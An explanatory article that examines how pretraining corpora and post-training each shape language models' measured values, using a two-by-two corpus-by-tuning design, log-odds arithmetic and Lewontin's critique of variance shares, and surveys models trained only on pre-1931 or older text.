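# Date- and domain-restricted pretraining as a test of where language models' values come from

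## Training stages, measured values and restricted corpora

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers turn these models into assistants, and when users ask them about immigration, the death penalty or what to do with a wallet they found in the street, the answers often lean one way. Researchers disagree about why, because a model goes through several rounds of training on different material. The lean could come from the enormous body of text in the first round, from the much smaller sets of examples and judgements in later rounds, or from the two acting together.

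One way to test where a model's values come from is to change the pretraining corpus and keep everything else the same. A team might train a model only on documents from before a certain date, or remove the documents on one subject, and then compare the model's answers with those of a model trained on the full corpus.

### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits web pages, books, news, forum threads and code into tokens (words or fragments of words). At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens), so it is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the average loss. Nobody grades the content, so the network is trained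 to predict a pamphlet and a rebuttal of that pamphlet in the same way. Developers call the pretrained network a base model.

Midtraining comes next in many recent models. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and define it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than the tuning that follows, that uses specialised data mixed with general text. One of their mixtures was 20% computer code and 80% ordinary web pages. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so only the data changes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, lists pretraining, midtraining and a further stage for long documents before tuning.

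Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with answers the model should give. The loss is again a negative log-probability, now of the answer given the prompt, so training makes the model more likely to give answers like the examples, including any stance they take. Datasets for teaching general helpfulness can carry such stances unintentionally. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, sampled value-related items from two popular datasets. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72.3% of the sampled items were neutral on their topic, while 67% of those from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, were supportive.

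Preference tuning trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers designed to differ sharply in values. One pair responds to the prompt "How do you think we should handle violent criminals?" The first answer calls the death penalty "a just and necessary measure" for the worst crimes. The second opposes it because it is irreversible and may kill people who were wrongly convicted, and recommends rehabilitation, mental health support and secure imprisonment instead. If the developer marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected, training pushes the model toward supporting the death penalty; if the labels are swapped, it pushes the model toward opposing it.

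There are two main ways to turn such pairs into changes in the weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the pairs themselves. For an answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the model now gives to y, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from where the model started.

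The other way is reinforcement learning. In its classic form, developers first train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is usually a language model converted to output a score, and it can rate answers that no human has seen. The model being trained as the assistant then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that this signal weakens when most of the samples pick the same option.

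### What researchers measure

A measured value is a model's tendency to favour one side of an evaluative question, under a stated prompt and scoring rule. This definition leaves open whether anything in the network resembles a conviction. It excludes factual questions. For example, Bhatia and colleagues treat "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as a test of values and a question about the current immigration rate as a test of knowledge. Measurements usually take one of four forms.

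The most familiar is a stance on a survey question. Liu, Xu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built on American opinion polls, and kept those on which the majorities of two groups disagree. For political party that left 200 questions. Their agreement score is

n(Democratic) / ( n(Democratic) + n(Republican) )

where each n counts the questions on which the model's answer matches that group's majority. A model that matched Democrats 120 times, Republicans 60 times and neither group 20 times would score 0.67, and 0.5 would mean equal alignment. The score ignores disagreement inside each group, as its designers acknowledge. Bhatia and colleagues let the model answer in free text instead. They collected five answers to each of 550 questions and had another model, GPT-4o, classify every answer as support, neutral or oppose. A value on their account is the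 average of those classifications over a topic, so a model can be, say, mostly neutral on immigration with a minority of supportive answers.

A second form is the choice a model makes in a scenario. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes a text in which a user offers two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. One task is a dice problem, which the assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose when it has the option, and the other is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off as the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the outcome that leads to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the test, the base model behind it typically gave each outcome about 50% of the time.

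Reward models allow a third kind of measurement because they can score any word as an answer to a prompt. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to rank a model's whole vocabulary. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, favored variants of "Freedom". To measure such differences across groups of words, the paper uses psychology word lists for agency (success, ability) and communion (family, friendship) and compares where each group falls in the ranking.

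The last form uses the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) have a model write text under a prompt that calls for some trait, such as cruelty, and again under a prompt that suppresses it. A second model discards incoherent or off-target samples. The researchers average the activations for each prompt and subtract the average for the suppressing prompt from the average for the other, which gives a direction v = h⁺ − h⁻. They check the direction by adding a multiple of v to the activations during generation and seeing whether the trait becomes stronger. Their example is a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, to which the cruel answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet.

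A model can have a value in one of these forms without having it in another. A network may contain a usable direction for cruelty while its ordinary answers stay kind, because a model can represent cruelty without being cruel by default. Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions about when a model "acquired" a value because they measured different things.

### Why a base model has no single stance

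Attributing a value to pretraining requires measuring a base model. Base models are hard to question because they continue text, and the text they learned from has millions of authors. Marks and colleagues give a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. Continuing the story requires some grasp of what Linda and David want and what the narrator intends. Researchers call such simulated characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more exactly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

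An idealised formula makes the consequence plain. If x is the prompt, y an answer and s a possible speaker, then

P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

The model's answer is a weighted mix of what different speakers would say, and the weights depend on the prompt. A question that opens like a church newsletter draws on different speakers from one that opens like a student forum. The 50% result in the coin test is hard to interpret for a related reason. It might mean that the base model has no preference between the tasks, but 50% is also the correct forecast for a coin.

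Researchers get around the problem in several ways, each of which affects the result. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrite questions as stories about a man named Alex, since base models have no training in following instructions. Bhatia and colleagues append the word "Response:" to the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues first give every base model a round of supervised fine-tuning so that it answers with an option number, which means they are no longer measuring a pure base model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses an empty system prompt as a neutral baseline across 106 models. The empty prompt leaves an assistant's trained character in place, but a base model has no trained character, so the baseline is not equivalent for the two.

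### Restricting the corpus, and what the answer would decide

Restriction by date selects documents by when people wrote them. If the dates are right, a corpus that ends in 1900 contains no debate about nuclear weapons and no chatbot transcripts. One such model, talkie, was pretrained only on historical text. Restriction by subject removes a topic without limiting the period, as when researchers filter text about AI out of a modern corpus.

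When an assistant shows a value its developers do not want, they need to know which training stage to audit or change. If the value comes from the pretraining corpus, searching the fine-tuning data will miss its source, and the remedy is a different corpus or base model. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is as much about values as about performance. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. If the value comes from fine-tuning, the obvious and much cheaper remedy is to clean the fine-tuning data, though Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

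### The rival positions

Marks and colleagues hold a view they call the persona selection model, which they credit to earlier writers. On this view, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formula above, tuning mostly changes the weights P(s | x). If this is right, training on an answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as someone in the nineteenth century might. Moskvoretskii and colleagues agree with this view, writing that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* concludes that an assistant therefore has a patchwork of values from many speakers, including some values that nobody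 intended.

Marks and colleagues, who support this view, think its strictest version, in which tuning only reweights existing characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They expect that much larger post-training could weaken the view further. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that some of the behaviours its models picked up from fictional characters were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, which are unlikely to match any coherent persona from pretraining.

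The opposing position is that post-training outweighs whatever the corpus contributed. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued this in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025), which concerns the assistant character and its history. Text about misaligned AI does affect a base model's priors, he wrote, "but those priors get massively swamped by post-training". He offered a toy model with one good persona and one bad one, in which extra discussion of AI risk in the corpus might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits. Two bits would multiply the odds by four, but if tuning supplied, say, twenty bits, it would multiply them by about a million. Since Hubinger's toy model also uses personas, the disagreement is largely about how far the corpus shifts the odds and how far tuning can shift them back. Sam Marks, later the first author of *The Persona Selection Model*, commented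 under the same essay that he too expected post-training to provide most of the assurance of good behaviour.

Others in that thread doubted the arithmetic. Vivek Hebbar thought that real training would differ too much from tidy probabilistic updating, and that the argument from optimisation pressure reduced the worry by at most a factor of two. The writer janus argued that traces of earlier chatbots in the corpus are hard to erase, even when later training changes how they appear.

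Bhatia and colleagues found in experiments that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances. Preference tuning on standard datasets rarely changes them, mainly because the two answers in a typical preference pair differ more in style than in values. But the researchers studied only post-training, and left separating its effects from those of pretraining to future work.

A third group of results suggests that the effect of one training stage depends on what happened in another. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) starts from a model midtrained on synthetic text about compassion for animals. Later training on helpfulness data eroded the compassion, while training on coding data preserved it. Liu, Xu and colleagues see something similar within post-training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced corpus removed models' existing political leanings. DPO on a balanced corpus left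 the models close to where they had started. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most safety-relevant traits of the Gemini models to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than to reinforcement learning, and warns against extending the claim to other model families.

Interaction also changes what a sensible analysis looks like. *Do LLMs Have Values?* fits each of ten value scores with the equation

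value = β₀ + β₁ · log(size) + β₂ · stage + β₃ · family + error

where "stage" is 0 for a base model and 1 for a chat model, and "family" stands for the lineage, such as Llama or Qwen. The equation gives tuning the same effect, β₂, in every family. If the stages interact, that effect varies with the base model, and the equation needs a further term for stage and family together.

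## What a restricted-corpus control can show in principle

Write V(P,T) for a measured value, where P is the pretraining corpus and T is the tuning, meaning all of post-training. V might be the probability that a model gives one of two answers to a moral question. Let P be either a restricted corpus (R) or an ordinary modern one (M), and let T be 0 for a base model and 1 for a model after one fixed post-training recipe. That makes four models:

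| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted corpus | V(R,0) | V(R,1) |
| Modern corpus | V(M,0) | V(M,1) |

### The two-by-two design

Each column of the table holds the tuning fixed and changes the corpus. The corpus effect is V(M,0) − V(R,0) among the untuned models and V(M,1) − V(R,1) among the tuned ones. The main effect of the corpus is the average of the two:

corpus main effect = ½ · [V(M,0) − V(R,0)] + ½ · [V(M,1) − V(R,1)]

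The main effect of tuning is the same average taken along the rows:

tuning main effect = ½ · [V(R,1) − V(R,0)] + ½ · [V(M,1) − V(M,0)]

The interaction is the amount by which the corpus effect changes once the models are tuned:

interaction = [V(M,1) − V(R,1)] − [V(M,0) − V(R,0)]

If the interaction is zero, the corpus makes the same difference in untuned and tuned models, and each main effect describes its factor completely. A large interaction can make a main effect misleading. For example, if the modern corpus raised a value by 0.4 in untuned models and lowered it by 0.4 in tuned ones, its main effect would be zero even though it changed the value in both.

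A single restricted model fills one cell of a two-by-two design that crosses pretraining corpus with tuning. Measuring a difference requires two cells, and estimating a main effect or an interaction requires all four. Comparing a tuned restricted model with a commercial assistant changes both factors at once, because the assistant has had different tuning. Comparing an untuned restricted model with a tuned modern one has the same problem.

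A restricted corpus gives a more useful comparison than no pretraining at all, because it produces a model that learned language from other text. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage as the model's actual behaviour minus the behaviour it would have had if that stage's updates had never occurred. This works well for a late stage. Without any pretraining, however, tuning would start from random weights and the resulting model would hardly write sentences, so almost every value would count as an effect of pretraining.

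The same paper offers a way to estimate a stage's effects from the records of a single training run, without training a second model, by adding up the approximate effects of individual update steps. The bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of steps between the start of the stage and the end of training, and the paper calls early effects in unstable training fundamentally hard to attribute. Pretraining is the earliest stage, so the method is weakest for the stage in question here. Training the restricted model takes far more compute but avoids the approximation.

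### What each outcome licenses

If the tuned restricted model shows the value, then modern pretraining text was not necessary for it, because the model was pretrained without that text. One such model is enough to establish this, provided that no modern text slipped into the corpus.

If a model trained only on old text shows a value after tuning, modern text may still have produced that value in the modern model, even though the value can arise without it. The result also does not show that tuning alone is sufficient, because the old corpus taught the model language and perhaps an earlier form of the value. Nineteenth-century writing includes abolitionist pamphlets and sermons on charity. Testing the restricted model before tuning helps to settle this. If it already favours the same answer, the old text was sufficient under that prompt. If it does not, the tuning made the difference, building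 on what the old text had supplied.

The absence of a value is harder to interpret. If the tuned restricted model does not show the value, modern text may have been necessary, but there are more mundane explanations. The model may lack a relevant concept, such as nuclear deterrence if its corpus ends in 1900. It may also be unable to follow a question with four options, or the prompt may not suit it.

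Liu and colleagues encountered the prompt problem with ordinary modern base models. They asked three of them to pick survey options by number, and all three picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The team declined to interpret these outputs as value preferences. If someone had compared a restricted and a modern base model this way, the two would have looked the same whatever they had learned, and the measured effect of the corpus would have been near zero.

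Extra questions in the same format can narrow down the explanations. Factual questions test whether the model can use the format at all. Questions about a value that the old corpus certainly contains, such as disapproval of theft, test whether the prompt brings out values. Explaining an unfamiliar concept in the prompt tests whether the concept was the obstacle. If the restricted model passes all of these tests but still lacks the value being studied under many wordings, it becomes more plausible that the excluded text was necessary for that value. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that tuning recipe, since one with more examples or a stronger reward might have produced the value without the text.

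An experiment on reasoning gives a clear example of pretraining data being necessary for a later skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems written as short stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One kind of story was common in pretraining and included problems of up to 20 operations. Another appeared only with the simplest problems, which had two operations, and the researchers varied how often it appeared. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning, split equally between the two kinds of story. A model was counted as solving a problem if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. When the rare story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. At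 1%, the skill did transfer, even on problems of 20 operations.

Some exposure was therefore necessary for this tuning to succeed. It was not sufficient for the hardest problems, because the pretraining examples of the rare story were all easy. In the two-by-two table, tuning had almost no effect in one row and a large effect in the other. The problems were arithmetic, so we can't assume the 1% figure holds for values. But the result suggests a risk for anyone building a restricted corpus, because a small amount of leftover excluded material could be enough for later tuning to build on.

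Comparing the untuned models avoids some of these difficulties. If the modern base model shows the value and the restricted one does not, tuning cannot explain the difference. The corpus is the likely source, although an old corpus also differs from a modern one in size, cleanliness and style. If neither base model shows the value but both tuned models do, tuning was enough to produce it with either corpus. If only the tuned modern model shows it, the tuning depended on something in the modern text, as in the arithmetic experiment.

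### Why corpus and reward add in log-odds

For one common kind of tuning, theory predicts how the two factors combine. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the tuned model should make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward r(x,y) − β · KL(tuned ‖ base)

The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's answers y to a prompt x, of log( tuned(y|x) / base(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models agree, and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible tuned model in a few lines. Treat the probability of each answer as a free number, require the numbers to sum to one (which brings in a constant λ), and set the derivative to zero:

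r(x,y) − β · [ log( tuned(y|x) / base(y|x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

log tuned(y|x) = log base(y|x) + r(x,y)/β + c

where c is the same for every answer to that prompt. Undoing the logarithm gives the usual form:

tuned(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

Physicists already knew this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that research on tuning language models (2026) largely rediscovered results known in control theory. Christian and colleagues write the formula with β inverted, so a large β means a weak penalty.

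Now take two particular answers, a modern one m and an older one o. Subtract the logarithmic equation for o from the one for m, and the constant drops out:

log[ tuned(m) / tuned(o) ] = log[ base(m) / base(o) ] + [ r(m) − r(o) ] / β

The left side is the log-odds of the modern answer after tuning. The first term on the right depends only on the base model, and so on the corpus, while the second depends only on the reward and the penalty. If both base models receive the same reward, the contributions of the corpus and the tuning add, so their interaction in log-odds is zero.

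The effects of the corpus and the reward add in log-odds but interact in probability. If L is the log-odds, the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), a curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. The same change in L therefore changes p a lot from some starting points and very little from others.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this dependence on the base model as a defect of the method. Suppose a reward model correctly reflects that people prefer one answer over another by 70 to 30, and the base model prefers the same answer by 80 to 20. With β = 1, the formula gives a tuned model that prefers that answer about 90% of the time. The limiting case is relevant to necessity because an answer to which the base model gives probability zero keeps probability zero under any finite reward. Real networks rarely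 assign an exact zero, but an answer that starts at one in a million reaches only about seven in a million when tuning adds 2 to its log-odds.

### A worked example

In an invented example, suppose a question has one modern and one older answer. Before tuning, the modern model gives the modern answer with probability 0.70 and the restricted model gives it with probability 0.10. Their log-odds are log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847 and log(0.10/0.90) = −2.197. Tuning adds 2 to each, as a reward difference of 0.2 would at β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used for DPO. The new log-odds are 2.847 and −0.197, which correspond to probabilities of 0.945 and 0.451.

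| | Untuned | Tuned | Rise from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted corpus | 0.100 | 0.451 | 0.351 |
| Modern corpus | 0.700 | 0.945 | 0.245 |
| Gap between corpora | 0.600 | 0.494 | |

The interaction in probability is 0.494 − 0.600 = −0.106, even though the reward pushed both models equally hard, because the modern model had less room to rise. The interaction's sign depends on where the models start. If the untuned probabilities were 0.10 and 0.01, the same tuning would raise them to about 0.45 and 0.07, and the gap would grow from 0.09 to 0.38. Someone looking only at probabilities might conclude that tuning dampens the corpus effect in one case and amplifies it in the other, although the same rule produced both results.

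The probability rises by 0.845 from the untuned restricted model to the tuned modern one, and the share of that rise attributed to the corpus depends on the order of the changes. If the corpus is changed first, that adds 0.60 and tuning then adds 0.245. If tuning comes first, it adds 0.351 and the change of corpus then adds 0.494. Averaging the two orders gives main effects of 0.547 for the corpus and 0.298 for tuning.

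The order at issue is the order in which a researcher moves between cells of the table, and either route is legitimate. The order of training is the same in all four models, with pretraining first. Averaging the two routes treats them equally, which is fair, but nothing in the models makes the average the true share.

The apparent contributions of the corpus and tuning also depend on the scale used. In log-odds, the corpus contributes 3.04 and tuning 2, regardless of which is changed first. Many studies instead record only the model's most probable answer. By that measure, both modern models give the modern answer and both restricted models give the older one, even after tuning, so the corpus appears to explain the whole difference.

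| Way of counting | Corpus | Tuning | Corpus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, corpus first | 0.600 | 0.245 | 71% |
| Probability, tuning first | 0.494 | 0.351 | 58% |
| Probability, orders averaged | 0.547 | 0.298 | 65% |
| Log-odds | 3.04 | 2.00 | 60% |
| Most probable answer only | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The example also clarifies Evan Hubinger's argument that post-training swamps whatever the corpus contributed. If tuning added 6 to the log-odds instead of 2, the modern and restricted models would give the modern answer with probabilities 0.999 and 0.978. These probabilities are almost equal, but the log-odds would still differ by 3.04. A hostile prompt that lowered both models' log-odds by 6 would restore the original probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10. Under this formula, strong tuning doesn't remove a corpus difference, but a test on easy prompts would miss it.

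### Lewontin's argument about shares

Richard Lewontin described the difficulty with shares in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), which discussed attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he observed, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to lay bricks with, measuring how much mortar and how many bricks went into the wall tells us nothing about their shares of the work. When causes interact in this way, no division of a single outcome between them is correct.

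Analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in a trait across a population is associated with differences in genes, how much with differences in environment, and how much with particular combinations of the two. Lewontin objected that these shares describe that population, not the causes of the trait. The shares change if the mix of genes or environments in the population changes.

In the worked example, suppose half the models were trained on the restricted corpus and half on the modern one, and half of each kind were tuned. The corpus then accounts for 77% of the variance in the probability of the modern answer, and tuning for 23%. If 99 of every 100 models were instead trained on the modern corpus, still with half of each kind tuned, the corpus accounts for 16% and tuning for 84%, even though the four probabilities are the same. Most available models learned from broadly similar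 web text, so a survey of them will tend to make pretraining look unimportant.

A developer also can't infer from a share of variance what will work. Lewontin pointed out that a simple change of environment can completely alter a trait even when its heritability is 1.0, meaning that genes account for all the variation. Likewise, if every model in a collection had the same tuning, none of the variation among them would come from tuning, but a new tuning recipe might still change them all.

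Lewontin wanted instead to use the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For a language model, that is the two-by-two table, extended to more corpora and tuning recipes. He allowed an exception when the effects are additive, meaning that changing the environment makes the same difference to every genotype. Each factor then has an effect of a definite size. The reward formula is additive in log-odds, so 3.04 and 2 do not depend on the order in which the factors are counted.

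Lewontin warned against assuming additivity because it is simple, or because the interaction turns out small in a narrow range of conditions. Models of one era are such a narrow range. The equation in *Do LLMs Have Values?* gives tuning the same effect in every model family. It might fit modern families well and still fail for a model trained on nothing written after 1900.

The philosopher Robert Northcott draws a less sweeping lesson. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), he defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, while the background stays fixed. On this definition, it makes sense to assign responsibility even for a single case, as long as one states the alternative and the background, but there is no single correct assignment. In his invented farm example, analysis of variance rates fertiliser as far more important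 to plant height than breed. But a farmer choosing between a small improvement in fertiliser, which adds 3 units to the average height, and a complete change of breed, which adds 5, should change the breed.

Under Northcott's definition, "pretraining accounts for 58% of this value" is shorthand for the claim that replacing this restricted corpus with this modern one, in models with this tuning, raised the probability by 0.494 out of a total of 0.845. The percentage would be different for a corpus ending in 1950, or for a comparison between two tuning recipes, which is often the choice a developer faces.

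Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, also criticizes Lewontin's examples for blurring the line between an effect, such as the difference between two plant varieties, and the measurable factors that might explain it. This obscures how hard it is to get from one to the other. The same difficulty limits the two-by-two design, which can show that switching corpora changes a value by 0.494 without showing whether newspapers, legal texts or internet forums caused the change.

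### When the contributions stop adding

The log-odds result holds for two particular answers, a fixed reward and a tuned model that reaches the mathematical optimum. Each condition can fail.

Studies often sort many different free-text answers into a few classes, such as support and oppose. The formula then multiplies the odds between two classes by a second ratio, the average of exp(r/β) in one class divided by its average in the other, with both averages weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the reward differs within a class, this ratio depends on the base model. For example, a reward for politeness would raise support more in a model whose supportive answers are mostly polite than in one whose supportive answers are mostly curt, even though the reward has nothing to do with the issue.

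Supervised fine-tuning does not follow the formula, because it trains the model to reproduce the stances in its examples, whatever the model's starting point. That fits Liu and colleagues' finding that balanced data erased political leanings through supervised fine-tuning but not through DPO. Under DPO, models with extreme leanings needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach the middle.

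The additive picture predicts this pattern for DPO, because balanced preferences leave the log-odds unchanged and a stronger initial leaning takes a larger change in log-odds to offset. But the leanings in this experiment came from earlier fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether leanings from pretraining behave the same way.

The penalty also has to be strong enough to matter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β, a network that cannot represent the ideal solution tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers and lose the base model's variety. Xiao and colleagues prove that with no penalty, the ideal model gives only a highest-reward answer, so the corpus should stop mattering. However, when Liu and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty weight of zero, some of their starting models still never reached equal alignment, whatever mixture of opinions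 they trained on. Training that stops short of the optimum can leave traces of the starting model that the formula does not describe.

Finally, the reward may depend on the base model, since developers usually build reward models from language models, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value differences from them. Suppose each model in the example is tuned with a reward model built on its own base, and tuning adds only 1 to the restricted model's log-odds but 2 to the modern model's. The tuned restricted model then gives the modern answer with probability 0.232 instead of 0.451, and the gap in log-odds widens from 3.04 to 4.04. Part of what looks like an effect of tuning is then an effect of the corpus, passed on through the reward model. Using one reward model for both would again add the same amount to each, but if that reward model learned from modern text, it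 would carry modern judgements into the tuning of the restricted model.

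## Language models trained only on text from before a set date

Several teams have trained language models from scratch on old text alone. These models could fill the restricted row of the two-by-two table, though most of the teams built them for other purposes. Some economic historians want a model that can discuss the politics of 1913 without knowing about the war that followed, and the developer of a model called GPT-1900 set it to work on physics problems. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come closest to asking about values. They point out that today's models all learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote, and they ask how much of what we know about language models is really about the web.

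### The models so far

The largest model described here is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers tuned it on prompts and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used modern Claude models as judge and conversation partner. They also trained a modern version on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

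In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, on the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. It does not seem to have come out by early autumn. In September, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, scored three talkie models, all with 13 billion parameters. In October, *Lüshi-1840* (Alex Liu, 2026) cited only the 13-billion-parameter talkie in a survey of date-restricted models.

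Ranke-4B is a family of models built by economic historians in Zurich and Cologne and named after Leopold von Ranke, the historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that they pretrain and fine-tune each model only on text from before its cutoff date. According to the developer news site daily.dev, which summarized the project's repository, the models have five cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and the team plans to release the data, checkpoints and code.

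*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. The researchers tuned it only on answers whose words came from an old source passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

GPT-1900 is part of Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project. Despite its name, the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla trained a separate base model on pre-1900 text only, so anyone using GPT-1900 as a control needs to check which version they have.

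The other two English models are smaller. *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes Mr. Chatterbox, which Trip Venturella trained on 28,035 Victorian books from the British Library. TimeCapsuleLLM, by Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian, was trained on London texts from 1800–1875 and only continues text.

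Some of these models were trained on languages other than English. Alex Liu's Lüshi-1840 was trained on Classical Chinese books. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three Polish models that were trained on the same corpus and differ only in size.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Corpus, in tokens | Main sources | Tuning | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13B | 260B | English books, newspapers, journals, patents, case law | Period text, then modern AI help | Base, tuned, and untuned modern twin |
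| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 4B | 80B | Historical text | Period text, by its makers' account | Data, checkpoints and code planned |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24B | 54B | Books, mostly from Harvard's library | Answers from period text, modern AI help with questions and selection | Base, two tuned versions, data |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29B | 22B | English text | Answers written by modern AI | Base and tuned versions |
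| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34B | 2.9B | British Library books | Chat | Model |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | Up to 1.2B | – | London texts from Project Gutenberg and the Internet Archive | None | Models and data |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 0.98B | 1.24B | 12,262 Classical Chinese books | None | Model, book list and scripts planned |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 0.05B, 0.11B, 0.35B | 6.7B | Polish periodicals and books | None | Models, corpus and code |

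All of these models are small by current standards, mainly because so little old text is in digital form. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Kocur notes that the one million words of carefully annotated nineteenth-century Polish would therefore support a model of only about a hundred thousand parameters.

talkie and Ranke-4B have exactly 20 tokens per parameter. TypewriterLM has about 7.5, so Luo and colleagues went through the corpus 2.6 times. Lüshi-1840 has only 1.3 and made almost five passes. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

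### Why the cutoffs fall where they do

talkie stops at the end of 1930 because of copyright. Works published in 1930 entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026, and the line moves forward by a year every January. Since the books are out of copyright, Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped that the makers would publish the training text as well as the model. Underwood and colleagues observe that the supply of usable text peaks in the century before 1930, which explains why so many historical models end in the first third of the twentieth century.

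Other teams chose cutoffs that mark a historical break. Luo and colleagues' corpus runs from 1700, the conventional start of Late Modern English, to 1913, the last full year before the First World War. Ranke-4B also has a 1913 version, and its later cutoffs include 1933, when Hitler took power, and 1939, when the Second World War began. Alex Liu's target cutoff of 1840 marks the First Opium War, which Chinese historians conventionally treat as the start of the modern era. Hla's second model, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff just before Einstein's papers on relativity and the photon.

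None of these dates was chosen to mark a change in moral opinion, so each cutoff suits some questions about values better than others. A model whose training text ends in 1913 could have learned from suffragists and their opponents, but not from the laws that gave women the vote nationally in Britain and the United States. talkie's corpus extends past those laws but stops before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and most of decolonisation.

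The cutoff also sets only the latest date in a corpus, and most of the text can be much older. Most of TypewriterLM's tokens come from 1800–1900, so comparing it with a web-trained model is closer to comparing the nineteenth century with the twenty-first than comparing 1913 with today.

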